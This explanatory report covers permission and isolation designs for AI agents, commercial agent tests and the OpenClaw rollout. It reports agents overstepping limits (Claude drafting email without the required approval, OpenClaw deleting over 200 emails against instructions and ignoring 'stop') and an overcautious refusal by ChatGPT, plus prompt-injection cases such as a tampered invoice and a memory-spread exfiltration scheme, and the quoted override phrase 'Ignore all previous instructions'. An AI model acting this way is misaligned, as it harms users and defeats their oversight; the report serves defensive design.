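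Michael and Roesner divide the work of a permission system into three steps. The user first states a policy, perhaps by picking from a menu or writing a sentence. The system then turns the policy into a form that software can apply. Finally, something has to enforce the policy when the agent tries to act. A menu choice such as "never" needs no interpretation, but a sentence such as "don't share anything sensitive" does. If a model translates that sentence into the wrong rule, fixed code would enforce the wrong rule every time.

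### Paying an invoice

Suppose a shop owner tells an agent, "Pay this invoice and send the receipt to my accountant." The agent has to read a supplier's email, move money and send a message that may contain bank details.

The simplest designs copy phone permission prompts. When the agent first needs access to the bank, the owner chooses "always", "once" or "never". IsolateGPT, one of the 21 proposals, stores these answers and applies them to later requests with fixed code. "Once" suits a single payment, but it doesn't limit the amount or the payee. Developers can't count on the common frameworks for building agents to add those limits. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited such frameworks and found that they control which tools an agent may use but don't, by default, authorise each call. Under those defaults, an agent given a payment tool to pay $200 could also pay $20,000.

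*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses structured rules that cover both the tool and the details of the action. One rule might allow a payment only if it is $200 to the supplier's account, and another might allow email only to the accountant's address. Fixed code compares every tool call with the rules and blocks any call that no rule allows.

In the current version of Progent, a model can draft these rules from the owner's request before the agent has read anything from outside. The request contains neither the amount nor the account number, so the first rules may allow the agent only to read the invoice. Once the agent has read it, the model proposes a rule for the payment. An SMT solver, a program that can prove statements about logical formulas, then compares the old and new rules. The new rules take effect automatically only if they allow nothing the old ones blocked. Any other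 change is an expansion and needs approval.

Suppose the invoice contains a prompt injection asking for the shop's bank statements. The injection might fool the model into proposing a rule that allows the agent to send them, but the solver would detect that the rule expands the agent's permissions, and the owner could refuse it. A false account number on the invoice is harder to stop, because the owner expects a request to approve the payment. Once the owner approves it, the rules allow the money to go to the fraudster.

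Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks that contain prompt injections. Attacks succeeded 39.9 percent of the time without Progent and 1.0 percent with it. In this test, software approved every expansion to imitate a careless user, so the low rate shows how well the model wrote rules and doesn't depend on anyone refusing an expansion. The rate was 2.5 percent when the first set of rules stayed fixed, and zero when a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion. Only 6 percent of updates were expansions, although the rule for paying the invoice would be one of them.

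Those tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. With Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, only 6.8 percent of attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5 percent with it. Progent can't yet control an agent that works by clicking on a screen, because a click on a "Pay" button doesn't include a payee or amount for the rules to check.

Another way to keep outside text from loosening an agent's limits is to set them before the agent reads any of that text. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) does this for coding agents. A model predicts what access the task will need, and fixed code turns the prediction into an upper limit on what the agent and its helpers can access. This is harder when the agent has to pay an invoice, because the payee's details are in the outside text. The owner would have to type them in or accept limits loose enough to allow payments to others.

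### Calculating the smallest sufficient access

A model that drafts rules may still allow too much. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates the least access a task needs. It builds on OAuth, the standard that lets a program use a person's account with another service without learning the password. Services such as Gmail already group their functions into bundles called scopes, and a program receives a token for some of these scopes. MiniScope reads the service's documentation to find which functions each scope includes, then works out which scopes contain others.

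When the agent submits a plan, MiniScope looks for a set of scopes that covers every function call in it. It counts the functions each scope unlocks and chooses the set with the lowest total. Suppose the agent needs to read an invoice and email a receipt. If a read-only scope unlocks 20 functions, a send-only scope unlocks 3 and full access unlocks 79, MiniScope requests the first two, which total 23, instead of full access.

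MiniScope lets the owner refuse each permission scope or allow it once, for the session, or always. It keeps the owner's real credentials, so the agent never holds them, and attaches them only to calls that the granted scopes cover.

Zhu and colleagues asked language models to choose the least access needed for a task. Proprietary models made the best choice in 70 to 83 percent of cases, and open models in 20 to 34 percent. This is a good reason to have a solver calculate the least access instead. But the owner still has to answer the resulting requests. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, 18 to 60 percent of interactions needed confirmation, depending on the type of user.

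A scope for sending email covers every recipient, so MiniScope wouldn't stop the agent from sending the receipt to a stranger. Zhu and colleagues accept this limitation so that MiniScope can ask users fewer questions.

*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) argues that the smallest sufficient access isn't always unique either. To find the accountant's address, for example, the agent might search the owner's contacts or old emails. Access to one would be enough, and neither includes the other. MiniScope would pick the one that unlocks fewer functions, but the owner might care more about privacy.

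### Following private data

Information-flow designs control where data may go. For example, the system might label a shop's bank details as private, and the label stays with them when the agent copies them into a receipt or an email. Before the agent sends anything, the system checks whether the recipient may have data with that label. It would let the agent send the bank details to the shop's accountant but not to a stranger, even if the agent had renamed the file containing them.

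Michael and Roesner describe several versions. f-secure and PRUDENTIA label data as public or private, while GAAP analyses the code an agent writes to carry out its task. GAAP is also the only one of the 21 proposals designed to protect users' data from the company that runs the agent.

Some of these designs also track whether data comes from a trusted source, so that a stranger's text can't steer the agent. Unless someone makes an exception, strict enforcement would block the payment itself, because the account number comes from the supplier's email. PRUDENTIA asks the user on every query whether to override its default policies, which brings back the effort that automation was supposed to remove. Users of these systems can often label their own requests but not outside data or tools, so the developer assigns those labels and decides much of what counts as private.

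### Predicting what the user would allow

A permission system could also learn from the owner's earlier answers. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 205 US adults trained an imaginary assistant by each answering 20 questions about what data it could share with tools such as a calendar or a tax program. For each item, they could choose to always share it, share it just this time, withhold it just this time, or always withhold it. Five of the questions included requests for data the assistant didn't need.

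Decisions depended on the subject and how sensitive the data was. Participants chose "always share" for 55.6 percent of items about entertainment but 22.2 percent of items about finance. Older participants chose it less often, and people who used AI more were more willing to share. Some became more cautious when the assistant made mistakes. When the assistant asked only for necessary data, 17.2 percent of participants never chose "always share", compared with 25.6 percent when it also asked for unnecessary data.

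Many participants still shared too much. They shared an item about 78 percent of the time when they wrongly believed the assistant needed it, and about 38 percent of the time even when they had correctly judged it unnecessary. No participant made the appropriate choice for every item.

People were often consistent, however, and often agreed with each other. Wu and colleagues used both patterns to predict decisions. They gave a language model a description of the user, some of the user's past answers, and suggestions from a second program. Like a film recommendation service, this program looked at what people with similar answers had chosen.

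The combined system predicted 85.1 percent of decisions correctly. A program that always answered "share" would have scored 69.3 percent, the rate at which people agreed to share in the test cases. With no past answers from the user, the system did slightly worse than that, at 66.9 percent. With answers to one to four earlier questions, it scored 77.7 percent.

In 1,000 decisions like those in the test, the system would share about 47 items that the user wanted to withhold, and withhold about 103 that the user would have shared. Withholding an item by mistake leads to an unfinished task or another question, but sharing one by mistake can permanently expose private data.

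The system's accuracy rose to 94.4 percent when it decided only the cases it was confident about, but it then left about three-quarters of decisions to the user. It was weakest on payment details, which the shop owner's task depends on. For these, it was right 59.1 percent of the time and refused 87.5 percent of the requests that users would have allowed. The agent would probably have to stop and ask before paying the invoice.

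These figures also leave out the hardest cases, because Wu and colleagues tested the system only on "always" and "never" answers, while more than half of participants' answers applied to a single occasion. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the user's choice, so a system that learns from people who share too much will also share too much.

### What the 21 proposals lack

Michael and Roesner found three aims in the 21 proposals. Twelve tried to reduce the effort of setting a policy, 11 expressed policies in a formal language with precise rules, and 12 enforced policies deterministically. They conclude that no proposal fully achieved all three.

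This is doubtful given their own classification, which lists a system called FORGE under all three aims because its users write policies in ordinary language, a model translates them into a formal language, and fixed code normally enforces the result. They don't explain why FORGE falls short. They also reviewed the August 2025 version of Progent, and describe it as requiring users to write structured rules. In the current version, a model writes the rules, a solver checks changes to them, and fixed code enforces them, so Progent arguably combines all three aims as well.

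But a system can combine all three and still enforce a bad policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which assessed an earlier version of Progent, warned that people make mistakes when writing rules by hand and that a prompt injection could lead the model to loosen them. The approval step for expansions now addresses the second problem if the approver is paying attention. No one had proved that the enforcement code in any of the 21 proposals worked as designed. Michael and Roesner think such a proof is worth attempting because this code is a small part of an agent.

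Only six proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of these, including MiniScope, allow it only between sessions. Two other proposals update their policies from the user's decisions but give the user no way to undo the update. If the shop owner changed accountants, such a system might keep sending receipts to the old one.

Even a button for removing permissions may not be enough to revoke an agent's access. *AC4A* (2026) lets a user describe a permission in a sentence, such as access to the calendar for July, and check the formal version before it takes effect. But permissions can overlap, so a user who has allowed access to October and later to the whole year could delete the second permission and leave October open if they don't notice the overlap.

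### Five commercial agents in mid-2026

Michael and Roesner tried five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in late May and early June 2026. They used test accounts, gave the agents access to a Gmail account or a folder where the product allowed it, and tried each setting.

| Agent | What the user could set | What the researchers saw |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (chatbot) | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | It sometimes created an email draft without asking under "Needs approval" |
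| Claude Cowork (desktop agent) | Access to a folder, including permission to delete files | Old sessions kept their permissions, and the app offered no way to withdraw them |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approval of each action that needed permission | Users couldn't approve actions in advance or turn the requests off |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Nothing for its remote browser | It opened Gmail freely, although chat mode needed permission |
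| Codex (desktop agent) | Permission requests, or an automated reviewer that was off by default | Once on, the reviewer covered every tool in the session |

The Claude chatbot's behaviour is the most troubling, because a user who selects "Needs approval" would expect to be asked. The browser's log marked the draft as not requiring approval. When Michael and Roesner asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their request. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but they reproduced the result at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. The only way to prevent it was to block the tool completely. A draft does little harm by itself, since the user can delete it, but the setting didn't do what its label suggested.

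In Claude Cowork, a new session started without the old permissions, so they could seem to have expired, but they still applied if a user reopened the old session. As far as the researchers could tell, users could permanently revoke them only through the operating system, where it allowed this, or by uninstalling the app.

ChatGPT's chat mode, by contrast, was too cautious. It refused a user's request to send a harmless test email that began "Ignore all previous instructions", a phrase common in prompt injections.

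Michael and Roesner conclude that these products pushed users towards one of two extremes, either frequent permission requests or automatic decisions that users could barely see or control. Codex is a partial exception because it made the reviewer an explicit choice. Despite the problem in Cowork, the commercial agents did better than most of the research proposals at letting users change their settings later.

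The researchers couldn't inspect the products' code, and the products have changed since. Auto mode has spread to most other Claude apps, so many users now start with an automated reviewer, which Anthropic has announced. This change doesn't show whether a user who chooses "Needs approval" always gets an approval request.

### Firmer enforcement or better questions

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) compared research with commercial practice. By their count in April 2026, 16 of 21 products let users set the boundaries of an agent's access, 15 asked for approval as the agent worked, and 14 let users write policies. No product asked users to label data as trusted or private, although eight papers proposed it. None used "intent anchoring", the paper's term for having a model check each action against the user's original request.

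Wang and colleagues argue that security depends on knowing what the user wants, and that only the user can supply some of this information. If a user has two accountants, even a better model can't tell which one "my accountant" means unless the answer is in its records. They also argue that a prompt injection that fools the agent may fool the model that checks the agent. They therefore conclude that researchers should improve how people express and confirm what they want, for example by having agents ask about ambiguities before starting work, requesting approval only for risky actions, and making it easy to narrow an agent's access.

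Part of their evidence that human control works best is that companies have settled on it. Whether companies had done so was already questionable when they wrote, because Claude Code's auto mode, which closely resembles intent anchoring, was available as a preview. Widespread use of permission requests also doesn't show that people answer them well, and Anthropic's testers mostly didn't answer them well.

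The argument about missing knowledge is stronger because it doesn't depend on how capable models are. It supports asking the owner which accountant to use, but not asking them to approve every step that follows.

Michael and Roesner agree that users need control and should be able to see how an agent makes decisions, but they want firmer enforcement that relies less on repeatedly asking the user. They also note that permissions sometimes have to work against the wishes of the person using the agent. One of the many people who use a customer service agent may try to get into someone else's account through it, and asking that person to confirm their intentions would not protect the account's owner.

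When the agent pays the invoice, fixed code can ensure that the money goes only to the account the owner approved, and a well-designed question can help the owner notice that the account number has changed since last month. Better enforcement alone would not have prevented most of the overreach in Yan's experiment, because users had approved it.

Few researchers have compared complete designs on the same tasks. In *Janus* (2026), Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues built a platform for such comparisons and tested six permission assistants with simulated users. Involving the user improved privacy and security, automated help reduced the user's mental effort, and no design was best in every situation. One assistant turned a single decision into a broader rule, which Yan notes could fit the first case but not a later one. Simulated users can be programmed to tire, but researchers can't use them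 to measure how quickly real people do.

Researchers also have no agreed way to measure how well permission systems work. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes counting wrongly blocked actions, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks a system prevents. Shi and colleagues mainly report successful attacks and completed tasks, Zhu and colleagues report excess access, and Wu and colleagues report agreement with users' choices. Readers therefore can't tell from the published results which design would best protect the shop owner.

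## Windows and Chrome: separate accounts for agents or the user's own rights

An operating system or browser can limit an agent regardless of the permission system the agent's maker has built. The designers of the operating system or browser must decide whose rights the agent gets. In late 2025 Microsoft began testing a design that gives each agent its own account on a Windows PC. Google's design for companies runs the agent in the employee's Chrome browser, under the same restrictions as the employee.

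Suppose the office manager of a small company asks an agent to tidy a folder that holds meeting notes, old receipts and payroll spreadsheets. The manager has permission to open the payroll files but hasn't thought about whether the agent should open them.

### An account for the agent

An agent started in the usual way has all its user's rights. On 16 October, in *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), Microsoft announced that Copilot Actions, an agent that clicks, types and scrolls through the programs and files on a PC, would instead run under its own standard account. Users share folders with that account much as they would with a relative who uses the same computer. Agents that use these features must also be digitally signed by a trusted source, so that Windows can block any that turn out to be malicious or badly made.

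The agent works in an "agent workspace", a separate Windows session with its own desktop. It can keep working while the user does something else, and it sees little of what the user is doing. As a side effect, anyone who tries to shut down the PC while the agent is active may get a warning that someone else is still using it, according to Microsoft's support page *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025).

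The feature is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and doing so turns it on for every user of the PC.

Agents in the workspace can get read and write access to six folders in the user's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Pictures, Music and Videos. At first, users had to turn off the whole feature to keep agents out of these folders. By 5 December 2025, Microsoft had a newer test version in which Windows asks for consent when an agent requests files from them. Users can also set a rule for each agent: always allow, ask every time or never allow.

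The rule covers all six folders together, so the office manager can't give the agent access to the receipts without also giving it access to any payroll files in Documents. The agent can then read the salaries and rename or delete the spreadsheets. Microsoft's principles, on the same support page, call for privileges that are "granular, specific and time bound", and permanent access to six folders falls well short of that.

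The separate account does protect files elsewhere in the manager's profile. If the payroll is in a private folder outside the six, the agent can't open it without authorisation, because Windows checks the agent's account against the folder's access list. The protection fails if the payroll is in a folder open to every account on the PC, since that includes the agent's.

Folder permissions also don't control what the agent does with a file it is allowed to read. One of the meeting notes might contain a prompt injection with instructions to email the payroll to a stranger. Microsoft warns of such attacks, and one of its stated goals is for users to approve every action an agent takes. But in the October announcement, it wrote only that Copilot Actions "may request additional user approval" for sensitive steps.

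### The reaction to an "agentic OS"

Most Windows users had no way to try any of this when Pavan Davuluri, the president of Windows, wrote on X on 10 November 2025 that Windows was "evolving into an agentic OS". The post, which advertised a conference, drew more than 400 replies, almost all of them negative, according to The Stack's *We have work to do admits Windows president after agentic fury* (2025). People who reply on X aren't a representative sample of Windows users, so the count is a poor guide to how common the objections were. But the replies and the press coverage show that people objected to several different things.

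Many users didn't want the agent features. Critics accused Microsoft of prioritizing automation nobody had asked for over performance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Windows boss posts lackluster response to ‘agentic OS’ backlash*. Others complained about bugs, inefficiencies and telemetry (the usage data Windows sends to Microsoft), as TweakTown's *After 'Agentic OS' backlash, Microsoft says it wants developers to choose Windows* reports. Making agents safer doesn't answer this objection, because these users wanted Microsoft to work on other problems.

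Some developers cared more about control of their own machines. One commenter quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft's Windows chief wants to turn the operating system into an agentic OS* said Windows didn't look like anything a builder "who wants OS control" would choose. A switch that is off by default partly meets this objection, as long as Microsoft leaves it off. It helps users less if they share a PC with an administrator who turns it on.

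The security objection was about what background agents might do with personal files. Windows Latest (2025) pointed out that the agents would also have access to installed apps by default. HotHardware's *Microsoft Responds To Security Concerns Over Windows 11's Agentic AI Shift* describes the separate accounts and limited privileges as Microsoft's attempt to ease such concerns. But Microsoft had announced both in October, so they weren't a concession to the critics of Davuluri's post.

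Davuluri turned off replies to the post. On 15 November, he answered a separate post by Gergely Orosz, a writer on software engineering, and acknowledged that Windows needed work for developers and experienced users. Windows Central's *Windows president addresses current state of Windows 11 after AI backlash* reports that he mentioned inconsistent dialog boxes, but ITPro found no details of what Microsoft would change.

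The clearest change to the agents themselves was the consent request for the six folders, which Microsoft introduced within a month of the post. The request gives users more control and somewhat reduces the security risk. It may not have been a response to the criticism, though, because the company had already promised in October to add more granular controls before general release. Microsoft also continued to build agents into Windows.

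### Containers in the user's own session

In *Windows platform security for AI agents* (June 2026), Microsoft announced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a broader system that other companies can use for their own agents. A container is a kind of sandbox. A developer or administrator writes its limits in advance, and Windows enforces them.

MXC can isolate an agent in different ways, so Windows now supports both separate accounts for agents and agents that run with the user's own rights. Session isolation, like the 2025 design, gives the agent a separate account and session. The first release supported only non-interactive sessions, which suit background jobs but not an agent that must click through desktop programs. Process isolation runs the agent's code within the user's own environment but blocks it from files and internet addresses outside its policy. Microsoft recommends process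 isolation for coding agents, which need to respond quickly, and GitHub's command-line agent uses it.

Microsoft's October 2026 announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of a coding agent that has to update a website. The agent may change the website's files and read the live server's settings, but may not change those settings. If it tries to change them to finish faster, the container should block the attempt. The agent also can't rewrite the policy that sets these limits.

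An administrator could treat the tidying job the same way by giving the agent write access to the notes and receipts and no access to the payroll. A prompt injection might still cause the agent to try to open the payroll files, but Windows would block it. This enforcement is deterministic and can be much narrower than a permission for six folders. But somebody has to know where the payroll files are and write the policy before the agent starts. If the payroll spreadsheets are scattered among the receipts, a person may have to separate them first.

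InfoQ's *Windows Platform Security and the Race to Secure AI Agents* (2026) reported in June that the early preview's documentation warned developers not to treat MXC's profiles as security boundaries yet, and that the filter on outgoing network traffic didn't work yet. Microsoft made MXC generally available in October. It also plans stronger isolation based on small virtual machines, partly because language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes.

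Tools for managing MXC across a company have taken longer. Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* that Microsoft promised in October that administrators would "soon" be able to set policies for some MXC containers through Intune, its system for managing company devices. By 17 November the company was presenting MXC as a framework for governing agents in businesses, according to *Microsoft Expands Windows Security for AI and Enterprise IT* (Noureen, 2026). On the same day, Microsoft (2026) announced that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents since May in Agent 365, its monitoring console. That figure doesn't show how many of the agents run on Windows PCs or in containers.

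### The employee's restrictions in Chrome

Chrome's agent feature, auto browse, lets Google's Gemini model work through web pages in the user's browser. Google's rule for companies is that if an employee isn't authorised to access or export certain data, the employee's agents won't be either. Mark Berschadski, a product director for Chrome Enterprise (the version of Chrome for organisations), set out this rule in *Future Mode Part 2* (2026).

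Chrome applies the employee's access rules to the agent. The paid version, Chrome Enterprise Premium, also extends data loss prevention software to agents. This software inspects data as it moves and blocks transfers the company has forbidden, such as pasting financial records into a public chatbot.

Auto browse works on web pages, so suppose the office manager's folder is in the company's online storage instead of on the PC. The manager's agent can open the payroll because the manager can, but if a trainee who can't open it asks for the same tidying, the trainee's agent can't open it either. A rule that would stop the manager from pasting the salaries into a public chatbot also stops the manager's agent.

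Microsoft's principles also say that an agent must not have more rights than the user who started it. But a Windows agent account starts with little access and gains more when somebody grants it, whereas a Chrome agent starts with the employee's access, and the employer has to remove whatever the agent shouldn't have.

Employers can do this site by site. Google's *Gemini in Chrome*, a help page for administrators, describes policies that control auto browse and list the sites where it may or may not act. A company could let the manager use a payroll website and keep the agent off it. This works less well when the payroll spreadsheets and the receipts are on the same storage site. According to the help page, auto browse isn't available to users with company-managed accounts, but Berschadski wrote in August 2026 about employees using it. Some companies may therefore have had to wait for the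 design he described.

The main weakness of copying the employee's rights is that employees usually have more rights than they use. The office manager may be allowed to move a payroll file into a folder that the whole office can read, but doesn't because everyone would then see the salaries. An agent that groups all spreadsheets together could make that move without breaking any of the manager's restrictions. A data loss rule might not catch it either, because the file never leaves the company.

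Google has added other checks that could help. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, compares a description of each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto the action. Like Claude Code's reviewer, it doesn't read the web page. But moving a file fits the request to tidy up, and the critic may have no way to detect that the file contains salaries. Chrome also limits the agent to sites relevant to the task, so text hidden in a meeting note shouldn't be able to send the agent into the manager's bank account.

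Chrome asks for the employee's approval before steps such as submitting a payment, finalising a contract or sending a mass email. These are all much bigger steps than moving one file. Berschadski gives no error rates for the critic. Google offers researchers up to $20,000 for finding a way to breach the agent's security boundaries.

### Whether the record can tell agent from person

If a colleague later finds the payroll in the shared folder, the company will want to know who put it there. What it can find out depends on which account the agent used and what else the software recorded.

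| Design | Account the agent uses | What marks an action as the agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Windows agent workspace | The agent's own | The account name |
| MXC session isolation | The agent's own, on the PC or in the company's directory | The account name |
| Coding agent in the user's Windows session | The user's | Tags that can be attached to the agent's processes and access tokens |
| Chrome auto browse | The employee's | A work log in the browser tab and labels in Chrome's history |

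A separate account gives the clearest record of who acted, because Windows can attribute an action to the agent without relying on the agent's own description of its work. Administrators can observe agent accounts with the same account and event-log tools they use for people, according to Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025). Microsoft's principles also say that Windows "should" be able to provide an audit log that reveals tampering.

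How to tell an agent's actions from the user's is less settled when the two share a session. Microsoft's developer guide *Build and run agents locally on Windows* states that Entra, the company's identity service, "will help" distinguish them. In October 2026, Microsoft still described this as coming soon.

In Chrome, the evidence is mostly in the browser. The storage service receives the request from the manager's signed-in session, so its log will probably name the manager unless the browser and the service share a standard for identifying agents. An investigator would have to match that log against Chrome's history, which labels the background pages an agent visited but doesn't show which file it moved. The work log might show this, but it contains the agent's account of its own reasoning, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw a user believe such an account when it was wrong.

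Even a correct record of who moved the file doesn't show whether the manager wanted it moved. If the manager chose "allow always" in March, a Windows log from May can show that the agent moved the payroll file and had permission to change the folder. To judge whether the agent overreached, the company would also need the manager's original request, and "tidy this folder" might be too vague to answer the question.

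## OpenClaw: employers and governments respond to an agent that staff installed themselves

Administrators can apply the Windows and Chrome controls only to agents the organisation knows about. OpenClaw spread in early 2026 largely because individuals installed it themselves, and many employers had no policy for it when it arrived.

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, first released in November 2025. It was called Clawdbot, then Moltbot, and got its present name in January 2026. Users run it on a computer and message it through WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack, as they would a colleague. It can clear an inbox, book a restaurant or check in for a flight.

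By default, OpenClaw has the same permissions as the account that installs it, according to *Case Study* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Unless the user turns on its sandbox, it can open any file the user can, including the files where it stores the passwords and tokens it uses. Version 2.0, released in August 2026, still left the sandbox off by default. OpenClaw usually uses an outside model such as Claude or GPT, so the company that runs the model may receive confidential files or emails without the user realising.

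Several features that make OpenClaw convenient also let other people influence it. If an employee connects it to a shared Slack channel, it may accept instructions from anyone there, in effect letting them use the employee's access. Users can also extend it with "skills", files of instructions that anyone can upload to a public marketplace. The security firm Koi Security found 341 malicious skills there on 1 February 2026 and 824 by 16 February. Some were disguised as YouTube downloaders and installed software that steals data from Macs.

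OpenClaw also keeps a long-term memory, so an attacker can spread a prompt injection over several messages. In IMDA's example, one message tells the agent to gather all relevant data in one place when it prepares financial reports. Another tells it to export any data gathered this way to an outside backup. Each instruction sounds reasonable, but together they cause the agent to send the company's financial data outside the company the next time someone asks for a report.

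By late April 2026, a public database listed more than 400 security flaws related to OpenClaw, over 100 of them rated high and more than 10 critical. The developers had fixed many of them, and popular software attracts more people looking for flaws, so the total doesn't show how dangerous an up-to-date copy was. But Krebs on Security (2026) reported that many users had also set it up badly, leaving the web page that controls their agent exposed to the internet.

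By 2 March, OpenClaw had 247,000 stars on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. Stars are closer to bookmarks than installations, so they measure interest rather than use. EyeShenzhen (2026) reported that hundreds of people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen on 6 March for free help installing OpenClaw. Fortune (2026) found that China's biggest cloud providers had all adopted OpenClaw or a spin-off within several weeks. IMDA describes the default settings as permissive, and people who need help with installation are unlikely to tighten them.

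### The first bans at work

In February 2026, WIRED reported that Meta and other technology companies were keeping OpenClaw off company devices. Attack of the Fanboy retold that report under the headline *Meta bans OpenClaw over security fears*, but the report rested on a Meta executive's warning to one team, which doesn't establish a company-wide ban. In South Korea, the technology companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun banned OpenClaw, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks* (2026).

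Massive, a company that sells web proxies (servers that relay customers' internet traffic), banned OpenClaw under its founder's rule to "mitigate first, investigate second". The rule makes sense for a program with broad access and unknown flaws, because a company loses little by waiting a few weeks but can't undo the theft of a client's password. However, the rule doesn't specify what the investigation must find before the company lifts the ban.

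Valere, another technology company, banned OpenClaw and then gave a team 60 days to work out how to make it secure, according to grith, a firm that sells security software for agents. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May the company was testing its own desktop assistant based on OpenClaw.

IMDA recommends this kind of experiment, as long as OpenClaw runs on a dedicated device or a separate cloud machine. Its advice draws on trials by Singapore's government technology agency and companies including Grab, Microsoft and Tencent. IMDA warns that an ordinary container may not isolate OpenClaw well enough, because containers share parts of the underlying system and a program can sometimes escape.

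### Restrictions and subsidies in China

In March 2026, Chinese government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office devices. Bloomberg reported this, citing anonymous sources, in a story that The Star reprinted, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). Parashuraman (2026) noted in *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* that Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

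Some notices banned certain employees from installing OpenClaw on office computers and on personal phones that used the company's network. One source said that a ban extended to the families of military personnel. Other notices only required approval before use. Several told staff to report any copies they had already installed so that the employer, which apparently didn't have a full list, could check and perhaps remove them.

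China's industry ministry also issued public advice on using OpenClaw, nicknamed the "lobster" in China. Huanqiu's *工信部:使用“龙虾”“六要六不要”!* (2026) reproduces the ministry's list of six things to do and six to avoid. The ministry advised offices to prohibit unapproved copies on internal networks, run approved ones on a separate part of the network with only the privileges they need, and keep full logs. A person should confirm important actions such as deleting files or sending data. Headlines about a national ban overstate this advice, which covers how to run OpenClaw at work.

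Local governments were meanwhile competing to attract OpenClaw businesses. *China's OpenClaw push* (Cheng, 2026) reports that six districts drafted subsidy packages within a single week. In its draft, Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, offered one-person companies grants of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) and planned "lobster service zones" that would install OpenClaw free of charge. *Wuxi High-Tech Zone launches supportive policies for OpenClaw project* (Cang, 2026) reports that the zone proposed up to 5 million yuan per recipient, also in a draft.

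Futian, another Shenzhen district, used a version of OpenClaw in its own offices. China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026) reports that the "Government Lobster" checks seven types of document when someone applies to change a health permit. It gives staff an opinion within minutes, while the manual check could take a full working day. These performance claims come from the district and the company that built the system.

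Who installed the software explains much of the apparent contradiction. Futian had commissioned a supplier and knew where its agent ran, whereas a bank clerk who downloaded OpenClaw had decided for the bank that it would run an agent. The free installation services are harder to reconcile with the warnings, because someone who gets help installing OpenClaw may then bring the same laptop to work.

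### How an agent deleted a safety researcher's email

Summer Yue is the director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, where she works on making AI systems do what people intend. For weeks she had OpenClaw manage a small test inbox, and it performed well. In February 2026 she connected it to her main inbox. Her instruction asked the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete and ended "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026).

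The agent began deleting messages without waiting for an answer. Yue saw this on her phone and told it to stop, but it carried on. She wrote on X that she had to run to her Mac mini, the computer hosting the agent, "like I was defusing a bomb". The agent had deleted more than 200 messages by the time she stopped it. It later apologised and promised it would not happen again, as IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports.

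According to Dataconomy, the larger inbox triggered a process that removed the instruction, whereas many headlines said the agent ignored its orders. LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* calls the process "compaction". A model can take in only so much text at once, and an agent's prompt grows with every email it reads. When the prompt gets too long, the software replaces the older part with a summary. If the summary includes the task of clearing the inbox but leaves out the instruction to wait, the model receives only the task.

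If the test inbox never held enough mail to trigger compaction, the fault couldn't have appeared there, and weeks of good behaviour showed only that the agent followed the instruction while the instruction was still in its prompt. IMDA recommends testing whether an agent still pauses for approval during long tasks with many steps, and such a test might have exposed the fault.

Yue's rule could have taken several forms, and some would have survived compaction:

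- As a sentence in the chat, it lasts only as long as the software keeps that part of the conversation.
- As a permanent instruction that the software adds to every prompt, it can't disappear in a summary, but the model may still fail to follow it.
- As fixed code that holds back every deletion until the user approves it, it works even if the model has lost the instruction.
- As a token that lets the agent read mail but not delete it, it makes the mail server refuse the deletion.

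The first two depend on the model, while the last two are enforced deterministically. IMDA makes the same distinction, warning that approval rules written into prompts are "not fail-safe" and that the agent may bypass or "forget" them. Deterministic enforcement also has drawbacks. With a read-only token, Yue would have had to delete the unwanted mail herself. With an approval step, she might have received a list of 200 messages with a single approval button, and the experiments on permission requests suggest that many people would skim the list.

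The attempt to stop the agent failed for a similar reason. A message that says "stop" only gives the model more text to process. Ending the program on the Mac stops the agent regardless of what the model generates. IMDA advises putting the off switch in a separate system that the agent can't reach or change. The agent's promise not to do it again offers no protection, because making the promise changed nothing in the software.

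A single incident can't show how often compaction removes a safety instruction, and this one is known mostly from the posts of the person it happened to. Compaction can also remove a user's instruction in Claude Code, so the risk isn't limited to OpenClaw.

### Whether a ban can work

A workplace ban is also only an instruction unless the employer enforces it. An employer can block OpenClaw on laptops it manages if its security software recognises the program's several names and many spin-offs. It has much less control over employees' home computers. If Yue's Mac mini was her own, a ban on company devices wouldn't have covered it.

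The employer still controls its own accounts. If an employee at home tries to give an agent a token for the company mailbox, the mail administrator can refuse to issue one. But an agent that works through a browser needs no token if the employee is already signed in. To prevent this, the employer would have to block personal computers from its services, which would also stop staff from checking their email at home.

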